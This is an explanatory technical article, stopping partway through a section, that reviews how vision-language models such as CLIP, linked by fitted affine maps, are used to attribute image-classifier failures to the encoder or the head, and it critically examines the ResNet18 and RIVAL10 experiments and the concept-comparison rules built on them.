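# Using vision-language models to localise failures of image classifiers

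## How an image classifier can be compared with a vision-language model

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "ship". Even an accurate classifier mislabels some pictures, and it is hard to find out why because the numbers it computes between the pixels and the label come with no description of what they represent. A vision-language model (VLM) is a network trained on images and text together, so its internal numbers are connected to words. Researchers have therefore tried to translate a classifier's internal numbers into those of a VLM, hoping to describe in words what went wrong. They usually use CLIP, a VLM that OpenAI published in 2021.

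### Encoder and head

Most image classifiers have two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns the image into a vector, called its embedding. The head turns the embedding into one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

A classifier's encoder can be much larger than its head. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) split ResNet18, a fairly small network with about 11 million parameters, just after its last pooling layer. The encoder consists of an initial convolution, which slides small filters over the image, four groups of further convolutional blocks, and an averaging step that outputs 512 numbers, or features. The head is a single linear layer. If w is the embedding formed by these features, the ten class scores are Aw + b, where A is a 10 × 512 table of weights and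 b holds ten constants. The head therefore has 5,130 parameters, less than 0.05% of the network's total.

The right repair depends on whether the encoder or the head caused the error. If the encoder gives a truck much the same embedding as a ship, changing the head will not help much, and changing the encoder means retraining the head too. If the embedding is fine but the head misclassifies it, retraining the head's 5,130 parameters may be enough. But an engineer cannot tell from 512 unnamed features whether they describe a truck properly.

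### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The measure of fit is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

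The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths. Each training batch contains N = 32,768 matching image-text pairs. The images and texts in a batch can be combined in N² ways, of which only N are real pairs. The training loss is lower when the cosine is high for the N real pairs and low for the N² − N false ones.

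A model trained like this can classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. One writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", embeds the captions and the image, and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. As Radford and colleagues point out, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. So CLIP also has an encoder and a head, and anyone can make a new head by writing new captions.

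Their best model correctly labelled 76.2% of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in this way. The earlier zero-shot record was 11.5%. The wording of the text also affected accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has both construction cranes and the birds), and most captions on the internet are longer than one word. Putting the name into "a photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates raised it by another 3.5.

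### From class names to concepts

The text used in this procedure doesn't have to name a class. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to concepts, which are visual properties such as "wheels" or "metallic". For "metallic", they wrote captions like "a photo of a metallic object" and "a photo containing a metallic object", embedded each one and took the mean as the concept vector. Averaging reduces the effect of any single caption's wording, and nobody has to collect or annotate pictures of metallic things.

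Methods for averaging text embeddings differ slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) describes averaging embeddings that have already been scaled to length one as common practice. This scaling gives every caption the same weight. Without it, captions with longer embeddings count for more. Rescaling the mean afterwards doesn't affect the cosine similarities, because they don't depend on length.

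*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of concept vector, notes that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate cones of the shared space. This makes a single cosine similarity between a picture and "wheels" hard to interpret. Comparing two concepts on the same picture is safer, because the offset that all texts share then largely cancels out. The strength predicates of Mangal and colleagues, which are statements of the form wheels > ears, are comparisons of this kind.

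### The map

All this applies to CLIP's own embeddings, but ResNet18's features are in a different space. Its third feature, for example, doesn't correspond to CLIP's third coordinate. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) found that a very simple translation between such spaces works well.

Call the classifier's encoder f and CLIP's image encoder g. Both can process the same picture x, so a set of n training images yields n pairs of vectors, f(x) and g(x). A perfect translation would turn f(x) into g(x) every time. Moayeri and colleagues allowed only affine functions, a matrix M and a constant shift d, and chose the pair that minimises the mean squared error:

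(1/n) Σ ‖M f(x) + d − g(x)‖²

This is linear regression, done once for each coordinate of CLIP's space. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives d = ḡ − M f̄, where f̄ and ḡ are the average embeddings. So the map sends the average classifier embedding to the average CLIP embedding, and only deviations from the average remain to be fitted. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero then gives

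M = C_gf C_ff⁻¹

where C_ff is the covariance matrix of the classifier's features and C_gf holds the covariances between CLIP's coordinates and those features (this assumes that C_ff has an inverse). In practice Moayeri and colleagues reached the solution by gradient descent. A fifth of ImageNet's training images was roughly enough.

The map is affine because it is supposed to show what is in the classifier's embedding, and an affine map can only rotate, stretch, mix and shift what is already there. A more flexible map, such as a deep network, could reshape the embedding so thoroughly that a good result would reflect the map more than the classifier.

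The fit also uses only pairs of image embeddings, without text or class labels. As an alternative, Moayeri and colleagues trained the map directly to classify ImageNet images against CLIP's text embeddings. Accuracy rose by about 5 points on tasks close to ImageNet but fell by about 11 points on unrelated ones such as textures and shapes. This is a strong reason to prefer the plain regression for debugging, where one may want to inspect information that does not help to separate the classes.

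It is a little surprising that a linear map works between networks trained so differently. *CAST* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for a map in the opposite direction, from CLIP's text embeddings to a classifier's weights. If CLIP's training loss is close to its minimum, some linear map takes each class's text embedding close to the typical visual features of that class, with an error on the order of the square root of the gap between the loss and its minimum. This bound covers only classes in the training data. For other classes, the argument relies on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions, which is plausible but not proved.

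The usual score for the map is R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / (squared error of always guessing ḡ)

An R² of 0 means the map does no better than predicting the average CLIP embedding for every picture, and an R² of 1 means it is exact. Many of the model pairs that Moayeri and colleagues tried scored above 0.6. But R² weights each direction in CLIP's space by how much the embeddings vary along it. The direction that separates pictures with wheels from pictures without them could have little variance, so the map could fail to capture it without lowering the score much.

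Zero-shot classification is therefore a better check. Moayeri and colleagues took encoders of about 25 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet, passed their embeddings through the map and compared the results with CLIP's text embeddings. Vision transformers trained without any labels reached 85% on a task with 17 coarse categories. On handwritten digits and house numbers, most models barely beat chance. This failure is somewhat reassuring, because ImageNet gives a network little reason to learn digits, and if classification through the map had worked anyway, the map would be a less reliable guide to what an encoder has learned. Most of the encoders did better than CLIP itself on colours, but that test used only eleven plain patches, one per colour, so it should carry very little weight.

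### A small example

Suppose that CLIP's space had two dimensions, with the caption for "truck" at (1, 0) and the caption for "ship" at (0, 1). The classifier has two features, w₁ and w₂. Its head uses w₂ as the score for truck and w₁ as the score for ship. Suppose also that the regression has produced this map:

(w₁, w₂) → (0.5 w₂ + 0.1, 0.5 w₁)

Photographs A and B both show trucks. The classifier's embedding of A is (1.2, 1.6), so the head outputs "truck". Its embedding of B is (1.6, 0.4), so the head outputs "ship", which is a failure. The table compares CLIP's output for each photograph with the map's output for the classifier's embedding of that photograph.

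| Vector in CLIP's space | Value | Cosine with "truck" | Cosine with "ship" | Zero-shot label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A, from CLIP | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | truck |
| Photograph A, from the classifier via the map | (0.90, 0.60) | 0.83 | 0.55 | truck |
| Photograph B, from CLIP | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | truck |
| Photograph B, from the classifier via the map | (0.30, 0.80) | 0.35 | 0.94 | ship |

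For A the two vectors nearly coincide, with a squared error of 0.01. For B the squared error is about 0.71, and the zero-shot label changes. The classifier's encoder may have lost the information that identifies photograph B as a truck, or it may have kept that information and the map translated it badly. These numbers are not enough to tell which happened, and the same difficulty arises with real networks.

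### RIVAL10 and the common set-up

The first experiments of this kind used RIVAL10, a dataset of ImageNet photographs introduced in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope et al., 2022). It has 21,178 training images and 5,308 test images in ten classes: truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, equine, deer, frog and bird. Each class combines two ImageNet classes, sometimes under an imprecise name. For example, the "deer" are gazelles and impalas, which are antelopes.

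The dataset is useful because it also records which of 18 attributes are present in each image. Eleven are parts or markings (wheels, wings, text, tail, mane, horns, beak, ears, floppy-ears, long-snout and colored-eyes), and seven describe the object as a whole (metallic, rectangular, long, tall, hairy, patterned and wet). The attributes carry a lot of information about the class, since a linear classifier given only the 18 true attribute values classifies 93.3% of the test images correctly. The annotations came from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a 20-image test, not from domain experts, as Hu and colleagues state. On control images with known answers, the workers averaged a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.84, which is decent, but some of the attribute labels must be wrong.

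RIVAL10 also allows a direct check of concept vectors. Moayeri and colleagues used the similarity between a mapped ResNet-50 embedding and a concept vector to predict whether the attribute was present, and reported an AUROC of 0.8. This is the probability that a picture with the attribute scores higher than a picture without it, so 0.5 would be chance. Parts of objects did best and colours did worst. (They count 28 attributes, including colours, where the paper that introduced the dataset lists 18.)

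Mangal and colleagues then put together the set-up that Hu and colleagues reused for fault localisation, for heatmaps of concepts and for run-time detection. It has three components:

- The classifier is a ResNet18 whose encoder learned from the whole of ImageNet. Only the head received further training on RIVAL10. Its accuracy on the test images is 96.73%.
- The VLM is CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, a vision transformer that also produces 512 numbers. As a zero-shot classifier it scores 98.79% on the same images.
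- The map goes from 512 dimensions to 512. Mangal and colleagues fitted it on the RIVAL10 training images for 50 epochs, and on the test images it has an R² of 0.786 and a mean squared error of 0.963.

That squared error, which both groups call low, can only be judged relative to the variance of the embeddings. Moayeri and colleagues rescale embeddings to a variance of 4.5 before fitting, and 1 − 0.963/4.5 is 0.786, so the later work almost certainly did the same. If so, the two figures are a single piece of evidence that the map accounts for slightly less than four fifths of the variation in CLIP's embeddings.

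Mangal and colleagues argue that the mapping between the two embedding spaces is good enough, mainly because most of the expected comparisons between concepts give similar results with mapped ResNet18 embeddings and with CLIP's own. They also report exceptions. In one, ResNet18 labels a plane as a ship and CLIP correctly classifies it as a plane, but CLIP's zero-shot head predicts ship when given the mapped ResNet18 embedding. They present this as evidence that the two spaces do not align exactly. A year later, Hu and colleagues treated the same pattern as a sign of an error in the encoder. Each explanation could be correct for different images.

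Two features of the set-up limit how far its results generalise. First, the map learned from only ten classes, whereas Moayeri and colleagues needed images from about a third of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to recover full accuracy on that dataset. Second, they acknowledge leakage between ImageNet and the RIVAL10 test set, so the encoder may have trained on some of the test images. The accuracy of 96.73% is therefore probably too high, and it leaves only about 160 failures to study.

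### Three different questions

The comparison with CLIP can serve three purposes, which need different evidence.

To find which part of the network failed, an engineer who knows the true label can run CLIP on the same picture and compare the zero-shot label of CLIP's own embedding with that of the mapped embedding. The engineer then attributes the failure to the encoder or the head, as in the table above. This test uses no concepts, but it works only if CLIP labels the picture correctly and the map is accurate.

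It is hard to tell from similarity in CLIP's space which concepts a classifier used, because similarity shows what the embedding contains, and the classifier may ignore much of that. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives an example in which the best-matching description for a "cat" prediction is "cushions". The photograph does contain cushions, but they are a poor reason to predict "cat".

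A follow-up paper, *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026), measured how often this happens. It shifted the classifier's embedding slightly in the direction that makes its mapped version more similar to a description, and checked whether the score of the predicted class rose or fell. For ResNet18, shifting towards the most similar description lowered the score in 43.8% of cases, compared with 83.0% for random descriptions. Choosing descriptions by similarity is therefore far better than choosing them at random, but similarity is still a weak guide to what drives a prediction. The paper's own method reduces the figure to 3.7%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the method selects descriptions by the same quantity that the test measures.

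When a classifier is in use, nobody supplies the true label, so a detector has to judge whether a prediction is wrong from the embedding and the prediction alone. It can be useful without explaining anything, provided that it flags many failures and few correct predictions. If the classifier is accurate, flagging even a small share of its correct predictions produces many false alarms. For example, a ResNet18 with 96.73% accuracy gets about 33 of 1,000 pictures wrong and 967 right. A detector that flags just 5% of the correct predictions raises about 48 false alarms, which is more than the number of failures.

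## Testing whether an error comes from the encoder or the head

Hu and colleagues use the map to decide which part of ResNet18 an engineer should repair after a failure. For each picture that ResNet18 mislabels, their test has four steps:

1. Take CLIP's zero-shot label for the picture. If that label is wrong too, drop the picture, because CLIP cannot serve as a reference for it.
2. Pass the picture through ResNet18's encoder and then through the map, which gives a vector in CLIP's space.
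3. Find the zero-shot label of this mapped embedding, using the same ten captions.
4. If it differs from CLIP's label, count the failure as an encoder error. If it is the same, count it as a head error.

If classifying the mapped embedding with CLIP's captions gives the right class, the encoder apparently worked, so the error must come from the head. If it gives the wrong class, the error probably arose before the head. Both parts can be at fault for the same image. Hu and colleagues count such cases as encoder errors only, because changing the encoder requires updating the head anyway.

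Two photographs of ships illustrate the two kinds of error. ResNet18 misclassifies both, while CLIP classifies both correctly. For one photograph, the mapped embedding is classified as "frog", so this is an encoder error. For the other, the mapped embedding is classified as "ship" but ResNet18 outputs "dog", so this is a head error.

### Results for ordinary failures

ResNet18 mislabels 163 of the RIVAL10 test images, and CLIP labels 145 of these correctly. Of the 145, the test attributes 61 (42%) to the encoder and 84 (58%) to the head.

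Dropping the other 18 makes little difference here, but it would matter much more with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where CLIP makes far more mistakes. The sample is small in any case. If the 145 failures were a random sample of such a classifier's failures, the 95% confidence interval for the share of head errors would run from about 50% to 66%. So the data only just support the claim that head errors are more common.

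*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) includes the test in SemaLens, a proposed set of tools for testing and monitoring safety-critical vision systems in aircraft and autonomous vehicles. Gopinath and Păsăreanu also worked on the original case study. The paper describes an encoder error as the encoder extracting the wrong concepts, and a head error as a bug in the head's logic. It presents research ideas and has no new measurements of the test, so this interpretation depends on the ResNet18 experiments. A little algebra suggests that the interpretation is too strong.

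### The test compares two linear heads

Radford and colleagues point out that CLIP's zero-shot classifier is linear, and *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes it as a weight matrix with one text embedding per class. The classifier for mapped embeddings can be written the same way, which helps in judging the test.

Let w be ResNet18's embedding of a picture, Mw + d its mapped version, and u_c the caption vector for class c, scaled to length one. The cosine similarity is

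cos(Mw + d, u_c) = u_c·(Mw + d) / ‖Mw + d‖

The denominator depends on the picture but not on the class. Dividing all ten scores by the same positive number does not change which of them is largest, so it can go. Now stack the ten caption vectors as the rows of a 10 × 512 table U. The zero-shot label is the class with the highest score in

U(Mw + d) = A′w + b′, where A′ = UM and b′ = Ud

ResNet18's own head computes Aw + b, which has the same form and the same number of parameters. The map and the captions together are therefore another linear head on the same 512 features, called the substitute head below. The two heads differ only in where their weights come from. Training on RIVAL10's class labels produced A and b, while regression on CLIP's embeddings of the same training images, combined with the captions, produced A′ and b′.

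This gives the two diagnoses a more exact meaning:

- A head error is a picture that the original head mislabels and the substitute head labels correctly. The embedding therefore contains enough information for at least one linear head, fitted on other pictures, to get it right.
- An encoder error is a picture that both heads mislabel. Some other linear head might still get it right.

The diagnosis of a head error is therefore better supported. The substitute head receives only ResNet18's features, so a correct label must be based on information in those features unless it is correct by chance. Chance is a real possibility when an embedding lies close to the boundary between two classes.

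The two-dimensional example from the previous section illustrates this. The original head outputs "truck" when w₂ > w₁, and the substitute head does so when w₂ + 0.2 > w₁, so their boundaries are parallel with a narrow gap between them. Photograph B, at (1.6, 0.4), is far on the wrong side of both boundaries, so the test counts it as an encoder error. Suppose a third photograph of a truck has the embedding (1.1, 1.0), which falls in the gap. The original head outputs "ship" and the substitute head outputs "truck", so the test counts this as a head error, even though the original head has little wrong with it and its boundary is only in a slightly different place. If the photograph at (1.1, 1.0) showed a ship, the original head would be right and the substitute head wrong, but the test would not consider the photograph because it only examines the original classifier's failures.

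So the split between 61 and 84 could partly reflect the difference between bad misses and near misses. One could check this by comparing how far the wrong class outscored the true class in the original head for each group. Hu and colleagues do not report these margins.

### Failures caused by an attack

They also applied the test to adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes these pictures in small steps. Each step changes the pixels in a direction that increases the classifier's error, then moves the picture back within a set limit if it has become too different from the original. The l∞ version used here limits the change in each colour value to 8/255 of its range, a change that people can hardly see.

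ResNet18's accuracy on the attacked test images was 0%. The test attributed 93.27% of the errors to the encoder, compared with 42% of ordinary failures.

This is roughly the right answer. The head's weights are the same before and after the attack, and the same head classified nearly all of the original pictures correctly, so the attack must have worked by changing the embedding. But the near-miss explanation predicts the same result, so the experiment can't tell the two explanations apart. PGD normally keeps increasing the error after the classifier's label has changed, so it tends to push embeddings well past the original head's boundary, and many will cross the substitute head's boundary too.

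Hu and colleagues also do not report how many of the attacked pictures CLIP still labelled correctly, although the test is valid only for those. The regression that produced the map used only ordinary photographs, so nobody knows how well the map translates the unusual embeddings that an attack creates.

An l₂ version of the attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, left ResNet18 with 96.3% accuracy and so produced hardly any failures to sort. Hu and colleagues conclude that ResNet18 is robust to it, but they set the limit to 8/255 for both the l₂ and l∞ attacks. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for this network, the l∞ limit allows a total change with a length of about 12, whereas the l₂ limit allows about 0.03. Because the l₂ attack was almost 400 times weaker, the high accuracy is little evidence that ResNet18 is robust.

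### Damaging the network on purpose

Because nobody knows the right diagnosis for ordinary failures, Hu and colleagues created failures with a known cause by replacing some of ResNet18's weights with random numbers. In one copy they randomised two neurons in each convolutional layer of the encoder. In another they randomised weights only in the final layer, the head. They later made a third copy with damage only in Residual Block 3, the third of the encoder's four groups of convolutional blocks.

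| Damage | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual Block 3, original split | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Residual Block 3, alternative split | 438 | 3,809 |

The test worked well on the first two damaged copies. It attributed 91% of the failures to the encoder when the encoder was damaged, and 98% to the head when the head was damaged.

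It would be easy to read too much into these percentages, because the damage was enormous.

CLIP labels roughly 5,000 of the test images correctly. Each of these two copies mislabelled around nine in ten of those images, about the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. The networks people debug in practice mostly work, so these two copies are not typical of them.

The result for the head was also almost guaranteed. Randomising the final layer leaves the encoder, the map and CLIP unchanged, so the substitute head gives every picture the same label as before, and that label is nearly always right. The test therefore classifies almost every new failure as a head error. Passing mostly confirms that the substitute head is accurate, although failing would have shown that the test was useless.

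After the damage to the encoder, the 405 head errors make up 9% of the failures. If the mapped embeddings were pure noise, about one in ten would still match CLIP's label by chance, so the substitute head was probably guessing as well.

A harder check would use damage that lowers accuracy by only a few percentage points. Hu and colleagues also compare heatmaps of the two kinds of error, but the heatmaps use the same mapped embeddings, so they are not an independent check.

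### At least 40 correct predictions with a wrong mapped label

In the head-damage experiment, damaging the head cannot change which pictures CLIP labels correctly and the substitute head mislabels. ResNet18 misclassifies 61 of these pictures with its original head and 101 with the damaged head (see table). So there are at least 101 such pictures, and the undamaged ResNet18 must have classified at least 40 of them correctly.

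| | Original head right | Original head wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute head right | almost all the rest | 84 |
| Substitute head wrong | at least 40 | 61 |

The true figure is probably closer to 50, since a head that guesses would get about a tenth of these pictures right by luck.

The original head labelled these 40 or more pictures correctly from their embeddings, but the mapped embeddings got the wrong label. They make up at least 40% of all the pictures with a wrong mapped label, so a wrong mapped label is weak evidence that the encoder has lost information. Some of the 61 errors attributed to the encoder could well be misattributed. We can't assume that the share is 40%, because the original head also failed on those 61 pictures, which makes a poor embedding more likely.

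The table's count of 84 head errors overstates the benefit of swapping in the substitute head. The swap would fix those 84 errors, but it would also cause errors on at least 40 pictures that the classifier now gets right. Among the pictures that CLIP labels correctly, the net gain is therefore at most 44.

Moayeri and colleagues judge maps partly by "retained accuracy", which is the target model's accuracy on mapped embeddings divided by its accuracy on its own embeddings. Hu and colleagues report only the squared error and R², but their counts imply that the substitute head is right for at most about 98% of the pictures that CLIP labels correctly. That is a good score for a map, but ResNet18 is right for about 97% of the same pictures, so the substitute head's mistakes are nearly as common as the failures it is supposed to diagnose.

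### The attempt to locate damage in one block

Hu and colleagues then tried to find the faulty layer more precisely by moving the boundary between encoder and head, which is partly a matter of choice. In their alternative split, the encoder ends after Residual Block 2 and the head starts at Residual Block 3. They averaged the output of Block 2 to make it smaller and fitted a separate map for it, which had an R² of 0.749, compared with 0.786 for the original map.

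Damage inside Block 3 should then produce encoder errors with the original split and head errors with the alternative split. The results matched this prediction for the alternative split, where the test found 438 encoder errors and 3,809 head errors. With the original split, however, it found 1,183 encoder errors and 3,064 head errors, so it attributed 72% of the failures to the undamaged head.

Hu and colleagues call this surprising but see some promise in the fall from 1,183 encoder errors to 438 when the boundary moves. The fall is in the right direction, but the method still identifies the wrong part in almost three quarters of cases, so it has failed to locate faults reliably, at least for this kind of damage.

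With the original split, the 3,064 head errors are pictures that the substitute head still labelled correctly from the damaged features. The damage had changed the features enough for the original head to misclassify these pictures, but had not destroyed the information about their class. "Head error" is therefore wrong about where the damage is, though it may still identify the right part to retrain. Training a new final layer could fix many of these failures with much less compute than retraining Block 3.

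With the alternative split, all 438 errors attributed to the encoder are misattributed, because damage in Block 3 cannot affect the output of Block 2. These misattributions make up 10% of the failures, compared with 2% when the damage was in the final layer. The two maps have nearly the same R², so R² is a poor guide to how well a map works in this test.

An earlier boundary makes the results worse because the substitute head, a single linear layer, must also do the work of Blocks 3 and 4. It may fail simply because a healthy network has not finished processing the image at that point. Hu and colleagues suggest more complex maps for future work. These would probably classify better from early layers, but they could also do some of the missing processing, in which case a correct label would be weaker evidence about the classifier.

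### Errors in the map

An apparent encoder error may instead come from the map. The encoder may have kept the information that separates ships from frogs, and the map may have lost it.

The way the map is fitted affects which mistakes are likely. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared two fitting methods on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes. Both methods fit an affine map from one layer's features to another's, in the same network or a different one. Direct matching minimises the distance to the target features, as Hu and colleagues do. Task loss matching adjusts the map until the combined network classifies well.

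Balogh and Jelasity checked whether each layer came out as most similar to itself. Direct matching passed every time, but task loss matching passed in only 64% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24% for the transformers. They found that a map trained for accuracy tends to produce unnatural features that happen to trigger the right output. Direct matching avoids this, which is a good reason to take the head errors in the ResNet18 study seriously. However, the map can still lose a small but important difference between classes, in which case the test wrongly indicates an encoder error.

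*Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out that a successful map between two networks does not mean that they perform the task in the same way, because the map only has to produce a small set of representations that are sufficient for the right behaviour. Even if a mapped embedding is classified as "ship", ResNet18 may still represent ships quite differently from CLIP.

There is one more uncertainty, and it affects the validation directly. Hu and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the map again after damaging the encoder. The only additional map they report is the one for the alternative split. The two possibilities have very different implications:

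- If they kept the old map, both heads had to work with features that neither was fitted to. Both could fail even if the damage had only rearranged the information, so the 4,271 encoder errors would show that the features had changed, which was already known.
- If they fitted a new map, the substitute head had a chance to adapt to the damaged features and the original head did not. Rearranged information would then appear as head errors, and the 4,271 encoder errors would be fairly strong evidence that the information was no longer available to a linear head.

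In the Block 3 result, the substitute head performed much better than the original head, which is easier to explain with a new map. But this explanation is only a guess, because the damage could have left the old map in place and shifted all the embeddings in a direction that only the original head is sensitive to.

### What a freshly trained head would add

A linear probe is a more direct way to find out what an encoder's features contain. It involves freezing the encoder, training a new linear head on labelled pictures and testing that head on other pictures. The probe uses neither CLIP nor the map, so errors in them cannot affect the result.

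*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) gives an example from federated averaging, in which several clients train copies of a network on their own data and a server averages the weights. This works badly when the clients have very different mixes of classes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way with ten such clients scored 43.1% and classified no cats or deer correctly. A new linear head on the same frozen features scored 64.7%. In the control, where all clients had similar data, the network's own head scored 68.3% and the new head 68.5%. So most of the loss came from a mismatch between the features and the head, although the averaging had also made the features slightly worse.

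The same study includes a test similar to that of Hu and colleagues. It used a sparse autoencoder trained on both networks to translate the failing network's features into the control network's feature space, then applied the control network's head, which reached 59.0% accuracy. The borrowed head could thus use much of the surviving information, but its accuracy was nearly 6 percentage points lower than a new head's. Some of this gap comes from the translation, because the control network's accuracy also fell, to 64.2%, when its features went through the autoencoder. The same kind of map error could inflate the number of encoder errors for ResNet18.

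Training a new head on each damaged copy of ResNet18 would help show whether its errors come from the encoder or the head. After damage to the encoder or to Block 3, the new head's accuracy would measure how much information about the class a linear layer could still use, regardless of how the damage affected the map.

For the undamaged ResNet18, training a new linear head in the same way on the same images should give nearly the same 163 failures, because the original head is already a linear layer trained on these features. The gain of just 0.2 points in the control above suggests the same. It would be more informative to train, say, 100 heads on different random subsets of the training images and count how many classify each failure correctly. If almost all do, the original head got that image wrong by chance, and if almost none do, the encoder is more likely at fault. Images in between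 are borderline, and it makes little sense to attribute those errors to either part. Each head has so few parameters that this test would take little compute.

*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* offers another option, which is to train a linear head on labelled pictures with a penalty for moving away from the zero-shot weights. A very strong penalty leaves the zero-shot head almost unchanged, and with no penalty and no text examples the method reduces to an ordinary linear probe. Varying the penalty on mapped embeddings would give a series of heads between the substitute head and an ordinary one, and one could see which encoder errors disappear as the penalty weakens.

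The result also depends on which pictures are used to retrain the head. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that rely on the background because it usually appears with the class. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of pictures where background and class were unrelated, greatly reduced this reliance. The features already described the object, but the old head gave too much weight to the background. Retraining on the original pictures would have reproduced the fault. The number of pictures also matters. In the federated averaging study, adjusting the existing head on 200 pictures raised accuracy from 43.1% to 53.3%, about half the gain from a new head trained on the full training set, and lowered the control network's accuracy by 2.4 points.

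Retraining the head does not always recover all of the lost accuracy. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), the training data contained a misleading feature that matched the class perfectly. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, about half way to the baseline of 87.75%. The earlier layers may have lost the rest of the information or kept it in a form that a linear head cannot use.

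## Describing errors with heatmaps of concept comparisons

The encoder-or-head test suggests which part of a network to repair, but it doesn't describe what the network got wrong about a picture. Hu and colleagues try to describe this by counting how often the network's embeddings of trucks are closer to "wheels" than to "ears". They do the same for hundreds of other pairs of concepts and look for pairs where the frequency differs between correct and incorrect predictions. The comparisons come from a logical language that Mangal and colleagues had designed for the more ambitious purpose of proving facts about classifiers.

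### Rules about concepts

The language, Con_spec, has two basic statements. One is predict(truck), which is true of a picture if the classifier labels it "truck". The other is the strength predicate: wheels > ears is true of a picture if its mapped embedding has a higher cosine similarity to the concept vector for "wheels" than to the one for "ears". "Not", "and" and "or" join these statements into longer ones, which also makes "if … then" rules possible:

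predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

A picture breaks this rule if the classifier labels it "truck" but the picture's embedding is no closer to "wheels" than to "ears". Mangal and colleagues describe such rules as formal explanations, because a classifier that satisfies them seems to give the label for the right reasons. This overstates what the rules show, because the encoder may encode wheels that the head does not use.

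Rules can also go from concepts to labels. The shorthand hasCon(wheels) means that "wheels" ranks above every concept on a list, usually of concepts unrelated to the picture. A rule can then require that any picture with "metallic" and "wheels" but without "ears" gets the label "truck" or "car". A classifier satisfies a rule on a set of pictures only if the rule holds for every picture in the set.

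Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL10's attribute labels to decide which comparisons to expect. They counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images of that class have it, and as irrelevant otherwise. Each pair of a relevant and an irrelevant concept gives one predicate that should hold. Of the 18 concepts, 6 are relevant to trucks and 12 are irrelevant, which gives 72 predicates.

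| Class | Relevant concepts | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| cat | ears, colored-eyes, hairy | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| dog | long-snout, floppy-ears, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
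| equine | long-snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| deer | long-snout, horns, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| frog | wet | 1 × 17 = 17 |
| bird | wings, beak, patterned | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| Total | | 522 |

The 70% cut-off has some odd effects. About half of the "equine" pictures show zebras and the rest show sorrels, which are chestnut horses. This is presumably why "patterned" falls below the cut-off and counts as irrelevant. As a result, under the rules, mane > patterned should hold for a zebra.

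Mangal and colleagues say that experts would normally write the list of concepts, but *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) argues that this is not feasible for a dataset with as many classes as ImageNet.

### Checking the comparisons on ordinary pictures

A strength predicate is useful only if it usually agrees with what people see in the picture. To test this, Mangal and colleagues computed the satisfaction probability of each expected predicate, the share of a class's test images for which it holds. They did this with both CLIP's own embeddings and mapped ResNet18 embeddings.

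For trucks the probabilities were high in both cases, except for the predicates that involve "text". Cars and the other classes gave similar results. Because "text" does badly even with CLIP's own embeddings, the fault probably isn't in ResNet18 or the map. The captions may be to blame. Mangal and colleagues put each concept into about 70 templates, such as "a photo containing a … object". A "text object" sounds more like a page of print than a lorry with a company name on its side. (The same templates produce "a photo of a tall", which can't help either.)

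They show these results as coloured grids without numbers, and "high" covers a fairly wide range. For the next step they kept only the predicates that hold for more than 95% of the training images. When they checked CLIP itself, this left 37 of the 72 predicates for trucks and 32 of the 45 for cars. Only 12 of the truck predicates involve "text", so at least 23 others also missed the 95% threshold.

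### Proving rules with a solver

A satisfaction probability covers only the tested pictures. Mangal and colleagues wanted to prove that a rule holds for every embedding in a region, including those of pictures nobody has taken yet.

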